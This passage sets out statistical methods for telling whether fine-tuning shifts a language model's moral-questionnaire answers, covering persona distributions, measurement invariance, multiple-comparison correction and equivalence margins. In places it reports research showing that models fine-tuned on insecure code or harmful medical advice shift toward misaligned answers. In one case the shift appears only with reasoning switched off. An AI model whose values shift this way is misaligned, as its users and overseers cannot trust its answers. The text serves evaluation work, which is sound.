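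| Authority item | Every item rises | One item rises | Changes cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +0.4 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Change in score** | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| **Paired standard error** | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The first two columns show the same change in score but support different conclusions. In the second, the edit changed the answer to one statement, perhaps because legal advice often covers its subject, so the result is weak evidence about authority in general. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) draws the same distinction. Measuring the randomness of the answers is enough for conclusions about these particular questions, but conclusions about what the questions are meant to measure must also account for how they were chosen.

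The third column would look like no change in a table of foundation scores. Changes often cancel out like this in tests of ability. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of model and task. In 145 of these, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they got different questions right.

### Personas and full answer distributions

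An edit can also change how a model plays characters without changing its average score, since answers can become polarized around the same mean. The developer should therefore give the questionnaire both without a persona and with a fixed set of personas. The set has to be the same before and after the edit, because *S* depends on which characters it contains.

To compare whole distributions, Costa and Vicente used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

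$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{r=0}^{5} P(r) \log_2 \frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

Here *P*(*r*) and *Q*(*r*) are the shares of answers with rating *r* in the two versions, and the divergence is 0 if the distributions match. The average divergence from the original models was 0.57 bits for models trained on secure code and 2.03 bits for those trained on insecure code. The original models diverged from one another by only 0.19 bits on average, although that figure includes each model's comparison with itself.

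This measure pools all personas and items, so it would be zero if the nurse and the punk musician simply exchanged ratings. The size of the disagreement between repeated answers adds information. When repeated ratings differed, they spanned a single point in 67 to 71 percent of cases after training on secure code and, depending on the model, two or more points in 49 to 74 percent of cases after training on insecure code. The pattern after secure code looks like ordinary variation, while the pattern after insecure code looks like a change of answer.

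A second instrument can show whether a result is specific to the first. Costa and Vicente repeated the GPT-4o experiment with a Big Five personality questionnaire, where *S* rose by 88 percent after insecure code and by 1 percent after secure code, so the polarization was not specific to the MFQ-30. They also had GPT-4o look up numbers in a table using the same answer format. All three versions answered correctly all 300 times, so a general failure to follow the format can't explain the result. For a suspected shift in authority, the vignettes would be a better second instrument than a personality test. Requests for advice would also be useful, because questionnaire scores have been poor predictors of advice.

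### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing after the edit?

An edit can also change how a model uses the scale, so the comparison is fair only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance between the two versions. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for replacing human tests with ones designed for AI, gives the standard definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

*X* stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying concern and *g* for the group, which here is the version of the model. Two versions with the same level of concern should give the same distribution of answers. In the usual model of a questionnaire, the answer to item *i* is

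$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ν is the item's baseline, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the concern, and ε is noise. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the λs to be equal. That is not enough for comparing averages. If fine-tuning makes a model more agreeable and every baseline rises by 0.4, the authority score rises by 0.4 without any change in ξ.

Language models' tendency to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content is a serious concern. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agreed with ordinary items tended to disagree with reverse-scored ones (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). Response habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in the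 models' answers and 9 to 16 percent in people's. Good internal consistency does not rule out the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Dorner and colleagues in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and in which consistency coefficients were good even though the factor structure did not fit.

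A developer can remove much of this error by pairing each agreement item with a reversed version. Suppose the original model rates a statement at 3 and its reversal at 2. The reversal is scored as 5 − 2 = 3, so the pair averages 3. If fine-tuning raises both ratings by half a point, the statement scores 3.5 and the reversal scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the average is still 3. A real increase in concern would raise the statement's rating and lower the reversal's.

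A formal test needs many respondents from each version, and the 100 personas could serve as these respondents. The developer would fit the five-factor model to both versions' answers, first letting the baselines and λs differ between versions and then forcing them to be equal. If the second model fits much worse, invariance has failed. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for survey respondents, uses a similar criterion based on the change in CFI, a fit statistic. By convention, a drop of more than 0.01 counts as failure. But 100 respondents is a small sample for 30 items, and the five-factor model fits even human answers poorly, so the reversed items are likely to be more informative.

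### Testing several foundations at once

Testing five foundations gives five chances of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Also testing *S* and *R* for each foundation makes 15 tests and raises the chance to 54 percent.

Holm's method corrects for making several comparisons at once. The developer orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. With *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, only the first two changes count as significant, because the third *p*-value, 0.03, exceeds 0.05/3. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison it runs, which prevents users from correcting only for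 the ones they chose to report.

Combining all the foundations into one score would avoid the need to correct for multiple comparisons, but it might hide the shift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear changes on two of seven dimensions of behaviour, while the overall score did not change.

### Why "no significant change" is not enough

A non-significant result is compatible with no change, but it may also be compatible with a large one. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on 228 questions from the MMLU knowledge test after training models on insecure code. Two models scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, with 95 percent intervals that included zero. A roughly symmetric interval centred on −2.3 that reaches zero also reaches about −4.6, so a loss of 4 points was not ruled out.

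An equivalence test assumes that the shift is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, and then tests whether the true shift is smaller than that. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large fall. At the 5 percent level, both succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin.

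The table applies a margin of ±0.25 points to four invented results and to the legal-advice example.

| Estimated shift | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 0.20 | −0.34 to +0.44 | −0.28 to +0.38 | too imprecise to tell |
| +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 to +0.15 | −0.03 to +0.13 | no shift large enough to matter |
| +0.12 | 0.05 | +0.02 to +0.22 | +0.04 to +0.20 | a shift, but too small to matter |
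| +0.50 | 0.08 | +0.34 to +0.66 | +0.37 to +0.63 | a shift large enough to matter |
| +0.19 (legal advice) | 0.074 | +0.02 to +0.36 | +0.05 to +0.33 | a shift, perhaps large enough to matter |

The first two rows have the same estimate, and neither is significant, but only the second is evidence of stability. As the third row shows, a difference can be detectable and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages in four models, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, within the paper's margin of 10.

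The margin should be based on what a shift would mean in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 percentage points by noting that its two groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart. For ratings, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of audio software, used ±0.25 on a five-point scale. On the MFQ-30, a margin of 0.25 would be slightly smaller than the 0.29-point gap between conservatives and liberals on loyalty in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' human data, and about a quarter of the gap on purity. That margin would still allow a single item to move by 1.5 points, so the developer might set a separate limit for items.

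Demonstrating equivalence takes a good deal of data. For an 80 percent chance of success when the true shift is zero, the standard error must satisfy

$$SE \le \frac{m}{1.645 + 1.282} \approx \frac{m}{2.93}$$

where *m* is the margin. For 0.25 this is 0.085, which eight wordings achieved in the earlier example and one wording did not. Halving the margin takes about four times as much data. Singh's published tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives only a 60 percent chance, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. The tables call for 2,164 questions to certify a compressed model within 2 points on MMLU, and an 80 percent chance would take about 3,000.

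The developer can claim that no foundation moved only if all five intervals lie within the margin. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because the chance of wrongly passing all five is no greater than the chance of wrongly passing a given one.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, because a wide enough margin makes any two models equivalent. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a margin declared in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data support, so readers can apply their own standard. For the second row of the table, that margin would be 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.13. Kaplan also reports the smallest supported margin and acknowledges that the study's reference margins were not fixed before the measurements.

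Even a well-run equivalence test covers only the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a benign control on questions about self-interest. The models were equivalent within 3 percentage points when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the harmfully trained model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than the control. A developer whose users can switch reasoning off would have to run the moral questionnaire in both modes.
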